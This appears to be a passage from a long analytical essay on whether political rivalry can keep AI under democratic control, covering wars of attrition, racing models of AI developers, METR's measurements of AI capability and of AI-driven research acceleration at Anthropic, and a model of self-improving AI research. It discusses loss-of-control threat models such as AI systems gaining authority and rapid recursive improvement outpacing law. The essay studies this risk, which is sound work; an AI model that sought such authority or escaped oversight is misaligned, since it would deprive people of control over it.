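A policy can persist even when everybody agrees that it has to change. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1991) explains why some countries let deficits and inflation continue long after it was obvious that they would have to stop. Some group will have to pay higher taxes or accept spending cuts, and each group holds out in the hope that another will give in first. Economists call this a war of attrition.

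Suppose that repairing the budget will cost two groups 100 in total. Whichever gives in first pays 70 and the other pays 30, so each gains 40 by outlasting the other. If another month of waiting costs a group 4, it should hold out as long as it sees more than a 10% chance that the other will concede that month. Both may hold out for a long time because neither knows how much waiting costs the other. A more unequal split makes this worse. If the loser pays 90, the gain from outlasting the other group is 80, and a group should hold out for a chance as low as 5%. A crisis has the opposite effect. If it raises the monthly cost of waiting from 4 to 12 while the split stays at 70 to 30, each group needs more than a 30% chance to justify waiting.

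Alesina and Drazen found this pattern in several historical cases. After the First World War, politicians in France, Germany and Italy mostly agreed that deficits had to fall, but the right wanted sales taxes and a flat income tax, while the left wanted taxes on wealth and higher rates for the rich. Raymond Poincaré stabilized France's finances in 1926 with a program much like one he had tried in 1924. Israel's government had earlier rejected much of what became its successful program of July 1985. In both countries, what people would accept changed more over time than the plan did.

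A dispute over AI rules could work the same way. Companies may agree that frontier development needs limits but disagree about whether the limits should fall on the largest developers or on those that publish their weights. The United States and China might both prefer that both be more careful, but each would like the other to go first. Such disagreements explain why restrictions come late, but we can infer little from them about whether AI systems will gain authority in the meantime.

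In Alesina and Drazen's model of a budget crisis, someone eventually concedes because waiting is painful, as when high inflation hurts most people month after month. Rapid AI development differs because it may make companies, investors and governments richer until shortly before something goes badly wrong, so nobody has much reason to give in early. In the model, the more a country adapts to instability, the longer it waits to end it. By the same logic, insurance against hacking by AI agents would be sensible for each firm that buys it but could relieve some of the pressure on legislators to act.

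These stalemates usually ended once one side had become dominant, and the weaker groups then paid more than their share of the cost of stabilization. That should worry anyone who counts on rivalry to keep power divided. Italy stabilized in 1922–24, as Mussolini was taking power. Germany's parliament let the government act by decree in 1923. Britain, where the Conservatives dominated, had settled the matter quickly. *Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) later tested the theory on a large sample of countries and found that stabilization was more likely in a crisis, under a new government, when one party held both the executive and a large majority, and where the executive faced fewer constraints. This evidence concerns deficits and inflation, so it may not carry over to AI. If it does, a long stalemate over AI is most likely to end during a crisis and with a stronger executive.

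### Who blocks a new technology?

The second and third steps of the rivalry argument assume that people in power will resist a technology that threatens them. Some historical evidence supports this. In the nineteenth century the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary opposed railways and factories, and their countries fell behind. On an index of industrial output per person that sets Britain in 1900 at 100, Germany rose from 15 in 1860 to 85 in 1913, while Russia rose from 8 to 20.

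Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, explain this with the "political replacement effect". All else equal, rulers like new technology because a richer country gives them more to tax. But new technology can also enrich a rival group, as industry enriched factory owners, or bring discontented workers together in cities. Rulers who fear losing power this way may block a change that would benefit the country as a whole, because nobody can credibly promise to compensate them once they are out of office.

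So not all rulers will block a new technology. Suppose a ruler takes in 100 a year without the technology and 150 with it. A ruler with a 10% risk of losing office each year lasts ten years on average, so total expected income is the yearly income divided by the yearly risk. The risks in the table are invented, and the totals don't account for people valuing later income less, but they show the pattern that Acemoglu and Robinson derive.

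| Ruler's position | Yearly risk if blocking | Yearly risk if adopting | Total income if blocking | Total income if adopting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very secure | 1% | 1.2% | 10,000 | 12,500 |
| Somewhat secure | 10% | 20% | 1,000 | 750 |
| Facing strong competition | 60% | 50% | 167 | 300 |

Rulers benefit from blocking a new technology only when they face moderate political competition. The added risk of losing office matters little to a very secure ruler. A ruler who faces strong competition is likely to lose office anyway, and blocking a technology that would make people richer makes that even more likely. Acemoglu and Robinson place Britain's and Germany's landed aristocrats among the secure rulers and the Russian and Austro-Hungarian monarchies in the middle. They also find that rulers block more when office is very lucrative and less when a foreign threat makes backwardness dangerous.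 For example, Russia's rulers changed their minds about industry after losing the Crimean War.

Elected governments today mostly resemble the ruler in the bottom row. A party that might lose the next election has good reason to want the growth and cheaper public services that AI may bring, and competition between countries strengthens that incentive. So the theory that best explains why elites block technology also predicts that governments in competitive democracies will usually welcome it, which is a serious problem for the third step.

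China's leaders could belong in the top or middle row. The IMF's *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise* (2025) reports that licenses, credit and contracts in China increasingly go to politically reliable conglomerates, and argues that loyalty is displacing competence. If so, fear of losing control is slowing innovation roughly as Acemoglu and Robinson describe, except that China's leaders want the technology and distrust only the people who would build it independently.

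Acemoglu and Robinson's theory may also fit AI badly because it assumes that new technology makes rulers easier to replace. AI might make them harder to replace, since a government could use it for surveillance and persuasion. Hadshar warns that such uses could help authoritarian leaders entrench themselves. Rulers would see no reason to block AI if they expected it to make their position safer or didn't notice that it threatened them.

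The theory also doesn't explain the dockworkers, who did not govern the country and feared for their jobs. Acemoglu and Robinson contrast their theory with an older one in which interest groups block change to protect their incomes. They object that a group strong enough to block a change could usually let it happen and then use its power to claim some of the gains, as long as it expected to keep that power. A union whose strength comes from its members' work on the docks can't expect that, because automation would take away both the jobs and the bargaining power.

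### Joint consent and acting alone

Political rivalry may do little to delay changes that one company or agency can make alone, even if it delays those that need joint consent. The dockworkers could stop port automation because employers needed a contract with them, and Fukuyama's city can't build its water system without money, permits and the cooperation of its own workers. A software company needs none of these to let its AI agents take over more of its research.

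Adding rivals makes a change less likely if all of them must approve it, but more likely if any one of them can make it alone. If five bodies must all approve a law and each does so with probability 0.8, the law passes about a third of the time. If five companies could each take a risky step alone and each holds back with probability 0.8, all five hold back about a third of the time, so at least one takes the step about two-thirds of the time.

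Recent votes on data centers are the best recent evidence that people can slow AI where companies need consent. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, by CNBC's count. They sided against the data centers in nearly every case, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026). Opponents complained of utility bills, water use and air pollution.

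These votes matter because frontier developers need computing power, which requires land and electricity that other people control. But the voters were mostly protecting their homes and household budgets. A data center that raised nobody's bills would probably have met much less resistance, even if it ran more dangerous models. A company that fails in one town can also try another, since the United States has more than 19,000 municipalities. Local votes against new construction don't affect the data centers that companies already have. The votes will probably make computing power more expensive and slower to arrive, and they would matter far more if whole states followed.

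Leicht's main historical example suggests that resistance can grow to that scale. Nuclear power looked unstoppable in the mid-1950s, but its growth in the United States stalled after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The Soviet Union also grew wary after Chernobyl, even though both superpowers wanted the technology for civilian and military reasons. A visible AI disaster could have a similar effect. Still, a company can start using a new AI model internally without permits or public notice, which is impossible with a nuclear plant.

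Congress declined to enact a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, so President Trump tried to impose one by executive order in December 2025, according to *AI and Its Discontents*, a sharply critical essay from Dispatches. Rivalry in Congress had blocked the ban but didn't stop the president from acting alone. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act, a state AI law, later that month. By March 2026, according to the same essay, Trump was embracing some regulation in response to public discontent before the midterm elections. Competition for votes can therefore speed up regulation as well as obstruct it.

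### Rivalry as an accelerator

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the strategy is partly a response to China's rapid military buildup, and that it requires the latest frontier models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) describes a slightly narrower requirement, that vendors must be able to deploy their latest models within 30 days, and this is to be "a primary procurement criterion" for future model purchases. So the Pentagon doesn't have to adopt every new model, but a company that cannot keep up risks losing contracts.

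The strategy also weakens vetoes inside the department. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) lists "speed wins" among the strategy's principles and describes monthly reports on how quickly projects deploy AI. A cautious official could previously slow a project by doing nothing, but officials who refuse to share data now have seven days to justify the refusal to an under secretary.

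Congress did not have to vote on any of this. It could still object, since it controls the military's budget, and existing law continues to apply. But rapid adoption is now the default, and it will continue unless the veto players in Congress agree to stop it. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

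Ordering faster adoption doesn't guarantee it. Forecast International points out that this was the Pentagon's third such strategy in about four years, which suggests that the first two did not bring the speed its leaders wanted. Soldiers can also use a model without giving it much authority, for example by asking a chatbot to summarize a report. The order is good evidence that rivalry between countries can push a government to adopt AI faster, but weaker evidence that officials are letting AI make their decisions.

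*The 30-Day problem*, an essay Lorna Enow wrote as a public policy student at Oxford, describes the fear behind such orders. China can put a new AI system into use without a parliamentary debate or judicial review, while democracies may need months or years. Enow thinks China's advantage is smaller than people believe, because haste and lack of scrutiny lead to bad systems. China's COVID-tracking apps, for example, produced false positives that kept people locked down. But governments can act on an exaggerated fear, and Enow warns that democracies that give up institutional checks to compete could win the AI race but lose their system of government.

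Rivalry at home can have a similar effect. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) starts from the rising cost of labor-intensive public services, which leaves governing parties vulnerable to anti-establishment challengers. They can use AI to cut costs, and a careful government will build procedures for using it, such as impact assessments and logs. The paper's formal model shows how these procedures can backfire after an election. Once the rules for acceptable AI use are written down and predictable, a new government's insiders can learn to satisfy them on paper while doing what they were meant to prevent. Alternation in power, which normally keeps governments accountable, therefore creates a risk.

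The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, expects competition to affect companies in the same way, forcing them to put AI systems in charge or fall behind competitors that do. It also predicts that political parties that use AI well will win elections. These predictions may be wrong, since a company with a bad AI manager could just as easily lose. But they show why the second step of the rivalry argument doesn't lead straight to the third, because someone who expects to lose from AI in general may still gain from adopting it before a rival does.

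### A model of racing developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model this kind of competition mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

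A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters more in the race than cutting corners. The three researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

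In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than letting an equally careful rival win, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But with probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and its AI would now be more dangerous, so it loses ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*), so safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

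If all teams know everyone's capability, only the leader and the runner-up matter. If the leader is ahead by Δ and has safety level *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ to overtake it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the runner-up, where *e* is the enmity between them. The two options are equally good when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader can maintain that level of safety without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. A leader with a small lead over a hated rival therefore takes very few precautions.

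In a third case, each team knows only its own capability, and weak teams take the largest risks. The table shows the probability of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

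More teams make a disaster more likely in every column, but they can make one less likely when skill matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 10 and enmity at 1, the probability of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team rarely beats four others.

More knowledge also makes a disaster more likely here, except that full public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when μ and enmity are both low. Complete ignorance is always the safest of the three cases. This complicates political control, which begins with finding out what AI systems can do. If a law makes developers publish their progress, each of them also learns how close its rivals are. A regulator could avoid some of this by collecting the most sensitive information confidentially, but the public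 would then have to trust the regulator. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can prevent the trust that agreements between teams depend on.

The model simplifies the race, so its percentages are not forecasts for real AI companies. It has one race, one winner and no second chance, while real developers release new systems every few months and can learn from failures. It also assumes that less care always means more speed. One reader in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, objects that developers may need some safety just to make an AI that works in the real world. Customers may also avoid unreliable products, which would reward care. Finally, the model assumes that the first powerful AI will be decisive. If it isn't, coming first brings less advantage, and developers have less reason to take risks.

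Anthropic's behavior still fits the model fairly well. Its 2023 safety policy committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its precautions could handle, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The new policy still allowed for a delay if Anthropic judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant, which matches the model's prediction that a leader can be more cautious when its lead is large. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organizers cited the dropped commitments among their reasons, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement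 calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026).

A company may use its competitors as an excuse for what it wanted to do anyway, and one case can't show how much rivalry influenced the decision. The pledge was also easy to drop, because Anthropic had made it alone and could withdraw it without asking a legislature or a regulator. Veto players could have blocked the repeal of a law with the same content.

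The LessWrong reader also suggested adding a government regulator to the model, and the simplest way is to set a minimum safety level. With five teams, enmity at 1, μ at 2 and no knowledge of capabilities, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the probability of disaster is 60%. If a regulator enforces a minimum of 0.8, all five teams choose exactly that, and the probability falls to 20%. No team loses its place in the race, because the rule slows them all equally. Every developer could reasonably prefer this rule to none, but it has to come from a legislature or an agreement among rivals, and both need joint consent.

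## How fast is AI improving, and how much of the speed comes from AI itself?

Rivalry gives AI companies a reason to go faster. Their speed matters for political control because faster progress probably shortens *T*, the time from the first public sign of a problem to an irreversible event. The two main measures of progress are the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Both track capability, not adoption.

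### Time horizons

The time horizon is a measure from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests frontier models. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that METR expects the model to complete with 50% probability. Models are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR has over a hundred tasks. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI model attempts every task six times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's chance of success to the length of the task, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take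 an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the trend with a larger set of tasks. Horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, growing by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Counting only models from 2023 onward, they had doubled every 131 days, growing by a factor of about 7 a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the same update, puts the latest growth at a factor of about 10 a year, up from about 3 before 2024. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing.

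METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The best models now fail too few of METR's tasks for it to measure their horizons precisely. If horizons have kept growing from 12 hours in February by a factor of 3.6 to 10 a year, they reached between 35 and 80 hours by early December, or one to two working weeks. This is an extrapolation that METR's tasks can't currently confirm.

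The tasks also differ from most real work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can grade the results. The human experts know as little about each task's background as a new hire would, so they take longer than someone familiar with the project. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. So a model with a one-week horizon may still be weak at open-ended research.

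### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, wear out. Once every leading model scores 95% on one, it no longer separates them, and developers move on to harder tests. That makes it difficult to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. The research group Epoch AI built its index to get around this problem. It takes results from dozens of benchmarks and estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is at the same time. In simplified form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

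score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link their tests.

Epoch scaled its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from 2025, has 150. The best score tends to rise in a straight line, so the index has no doubling time. During 2024, the rate of increase rose from about 8 points a year to about 15.

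A point on this scale has no meaning outside it. The formula can't establish whether a rise from 150 to 160 is as big an improvement as a rise from 130 to 140, because that depends on how the difficulty of the tasks is assumed to be spread out. Different assumptions stretch or squeeze different parts of the scale, which seriously limits its use for judging whether AI is improving "twice as fast". The index also shares some weaknesses with time horizons, since most benchmarks consist of questions with clear answers and developers can tune their models to do well on them.

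### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether progress has accelerated inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. The scores covered unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to try those models itself.

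Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Most of the public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A LessWrong user who replotted the data puts the new trend at 29 points a year (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026), which implies the old trend was about 15.

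The confidence interval covers uncertainty about each model's score, but not about which models to include or how task difficulty is distributed. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices, and METR thinks most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The public scores are therefore compatible with both almost no acceleration and nearly a tripling.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because the scores understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

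Data from unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. Adding newer internal models raised the estimate from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier to 1.9, and a single jump at Mythos no longer explained the data. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from that jump. According to dprkay, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. That reading would make the lasting acceleration smaller, but still substantial.

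METR's overall judgment rests largely on evidence that outsiders cannot check. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

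METR took no payment from Anthropic for the work behind that judgment, although it did accept free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also disclosed that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. These facts show how much an outside evaluator depends on the company it evaluates, but they give little reason to think that METR got the answer wrong.

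### What the public knew, and when

The faster pace began around October 2025, and METR's assessment came out 13 months later. In between, Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

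Anthropic's own tests were also becoming less useful. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had lowered its confidence in its assessment because its most concrete evaluations were starting to saturate, meaning that better models no longer scored noticeably higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

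Anthropic's July 2026 safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its November 2026 securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted text.

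The dispute is over a small numerical difference, but it matters for response time, which starts with the first public sign of a problem. In this case, a company and the evaluator it chose have known more than legislators for months.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI's contribution. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

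Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The redactions hide much of the reasoning behind METR's 80% figure.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation based on public data. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments, argues that Anthropic's acceleration resembles an earlier one at OpenAI. OpenAI's slope on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Anthropic's slope didn't change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents weren't yet good enough, so Anthropic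 may simply have made the same improvement in training a year later.

I find no easy answer to this in the published figures.

Both explanations predict a lasting change of slope. But OpenAI's programmers use AI agents too, so if agents were the main cause, OpenAI's slope should have risen a second time, and nostalgebraist sees no sign that the industry as a whole has sped up twice. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, though METR's redacted evidence may. The figure of 1.4 for all developers is compatible with the view that Anthropic was partly catching up.

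Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI has made researchers more productive but thinks 80% gives it too much credit. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and this is separate from the computing power that goes into training the final model. If AI lets them produce more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, in which

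software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labor and research compute grow at the same rate, labor accounts for 55% of their joint effect. As a rough illustration, 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, and Tadepalli's own estimate is also below half. However, he infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it. And if the company bought that computing power because AI had made researchers more productive, AI was arguably still an indirect cause.

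### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have made the company's researchers far more than twice as fast.

AI progress comes from more training compute and better software, meaning algorithms that get more out of the same computing power. Suppose progress used to be 10 units a year, 4 from compute and 6 from software. If it doubles to 20 while compute still supplies 4, software has to supply 16, about 2.7 times as much as before. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

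Better software in turn requires both labor and experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so that software progress is proportional to the square root of labor times the square root of research compute. If research compute stays on its old trend, labor has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Each new improvement then takes more work, so a speed-up that was enough to double progress in late 2025 would not be enough to double it a year later. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about 10, but stresses that it could be substantially higher or lower.

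She compares each researcher to someone who lives through ten days for every day that passes outside, and who thinks, reads, writes and talks at that speed. This is different from each researcher having the output of a ten-person team, since ten people get in one another's way.

The result depends heavily on the figure for overall progress. The table shows the first two steps applied to several of METR's estimates, using the invented split of 4 units from compute and 6 from software and assuming that the whole acceleration comes from research. The last column shows the result if research compute grows in step with labor, as Tadepalli suspects.

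| Overall progress | Software progress | Labor, if research compute keeps to its trend | Labor, if research compute grows in step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 2.9 times | 4.2 times | 17 times | 4.2 times |

Much of the argument therefore depends on the assumption about research compute. At METR's main estimate of 1.9, that assumption determines whether researchers are about six times as fast or two and a half times as fast.

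The estimate of extra labor also depends on the weight given to labor. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 instead of 0.5, a 2.7-fold rise in software progress needs about 6 times the labor rather than 7. With a weight of 0.3, it needs about 26 times, which is hard to believe. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson takes the doubling as evidence against the strongest version of the view that experiments are the bottleneck, because if that version were true, extra labor would have achieved very little. He thinks such a bottleneck could still appear later. He also thinks some of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning making improvements easier to find, in which case less extra labor would explain the same acceleration.

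Cotra seems right that if other inputs didn't speed up, labor must have sped up by more than overall progress did. Her figure of 10 is much less certain, because it requires an acceleration of about 2, caused mostly by AI, with no unusual growth in research compute. Whether the acceleration will compound, as she fears, is a separate question.

### Code and research that AI does at Anthropic

Anthropic also publishes measurements of how much work its models do. The table includes the rise in AI-written code, along with figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and from the technology site Tom's Hardware.

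| Measure at Anthropic | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code written by AI | Low single digits (January 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Code merged per engineer | 1 (average before 2025) | 8 (second quarter of 2026) |
| Success on the hardest, least specified coding tasks | 26% (about November 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Speed-up of training code in a recurring test | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) |
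| Research completed with only high-level supervision | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

Anthropic warns that eight times as much code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what this increase implies for research as a whole. In a simple model, coding and all other work count equally and multiply together, so eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research. If coding counts for only a third, research doubles. Every standard model Kwa tried gave more than a doubling, provided that a line of code today is as good and as concise as one from before 2025. That condition is doubtful, because AI can easily produce longer code than a person would. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

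The rise from 1% to 26% in only five months is more relevant to the automation of AI research than a count of lines of code, because it concerns whole pieces of research. Still, people supervised the work, and the easiest quarter of the research may contribute much less than a quarter of the progress. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

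### Why staff surveys are weak evidence

Companies also ask their employees how much AI helps them. In February 2026 Anthropic used such a survey to support its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 carried very little risk of automating research and causing a catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) replied that the survey provided little evidence about the risk because too few people had taken part, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It added that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

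People are also bad at judging how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are far better, but people may be no better at estimating their effect.

Later surveys at Anthropic produced much larger numbers. Staff put the productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview at about 4 times. Greenblatt writes in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that, if taken literally, this would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast, meetings included, without any AI. He thought that very unlikely. By October, staff voting with emoji in informal Slack polls gave an average answer of about 12 times for the best internal model. Cotra's figure was 10, and she calls the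 match surprisingly good. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. An employee who finishes a task 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to run, or may be doing tasks that weren't worth doing before.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a controlled pilot experiment, which avoids the need to ask for opinions. The pilot randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups had AI, so this is the gain from switching to a newer model, and the gain over working without AI could be much larger. The result also comes from a single task with a clear numerical goal, the kind of work that suits current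 models best.

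## Could AI progress accelerate faster than a law can be passed?

Even a single doubling in the pace of AI research would leave governments less time to act. Cotra fears that the acceleration will compound, and writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year. How likely this is depends on how quickly good ideas run out and on what research needs besides researchers.

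### A workforce that improves itself

Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce by taking over more of AI research, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. The loop could run through software alone. A company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips require factories that take years to build.

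They estimate the size of such a workforce from OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 of them on a research task that would take a person a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million full-time researchers, or 2 million to 200 million once they allow for uncertainty. The estimate assumes that OpenAI uses its models for nothing else and that expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's models. But frontier developers employ only thousands of researchers, so even a hundredth of the estimate would be many times their current research staff.

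Older technologies have feedback loops too. Faster chips, for example, run better software for designing chips. But people still do much of the work in those loops, and the people don't get faster. Full automation of AI research would remove that limit.

### Why the dividing line is 1

Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. Software efficiency is the amount of work AI systems get out of a given amount of computing power.

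Suppose AI systems do all the research and take 12 months to double the total amount done so far. If that doubles the efficiency of their software *r* times, they then work 2^*r* times as fast. The next doubling of total research requires twice as much work, so it takes 12 × 2/2^*r* months. If *r* is 1, each doubling takes 12 months and progress continues at a steady rate. If *r* is 1.5, the next two doublings take 8.5 and 6 months, and the intervals shrink so quickly that any number of doublings, including the first, would take less than 41 months in total. If *r* is 0.7, the next two take 15 and 18 months, and progress slows.

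*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Its central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues conclude that if *r* stayed at these levels after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

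### Response times in the simplest model

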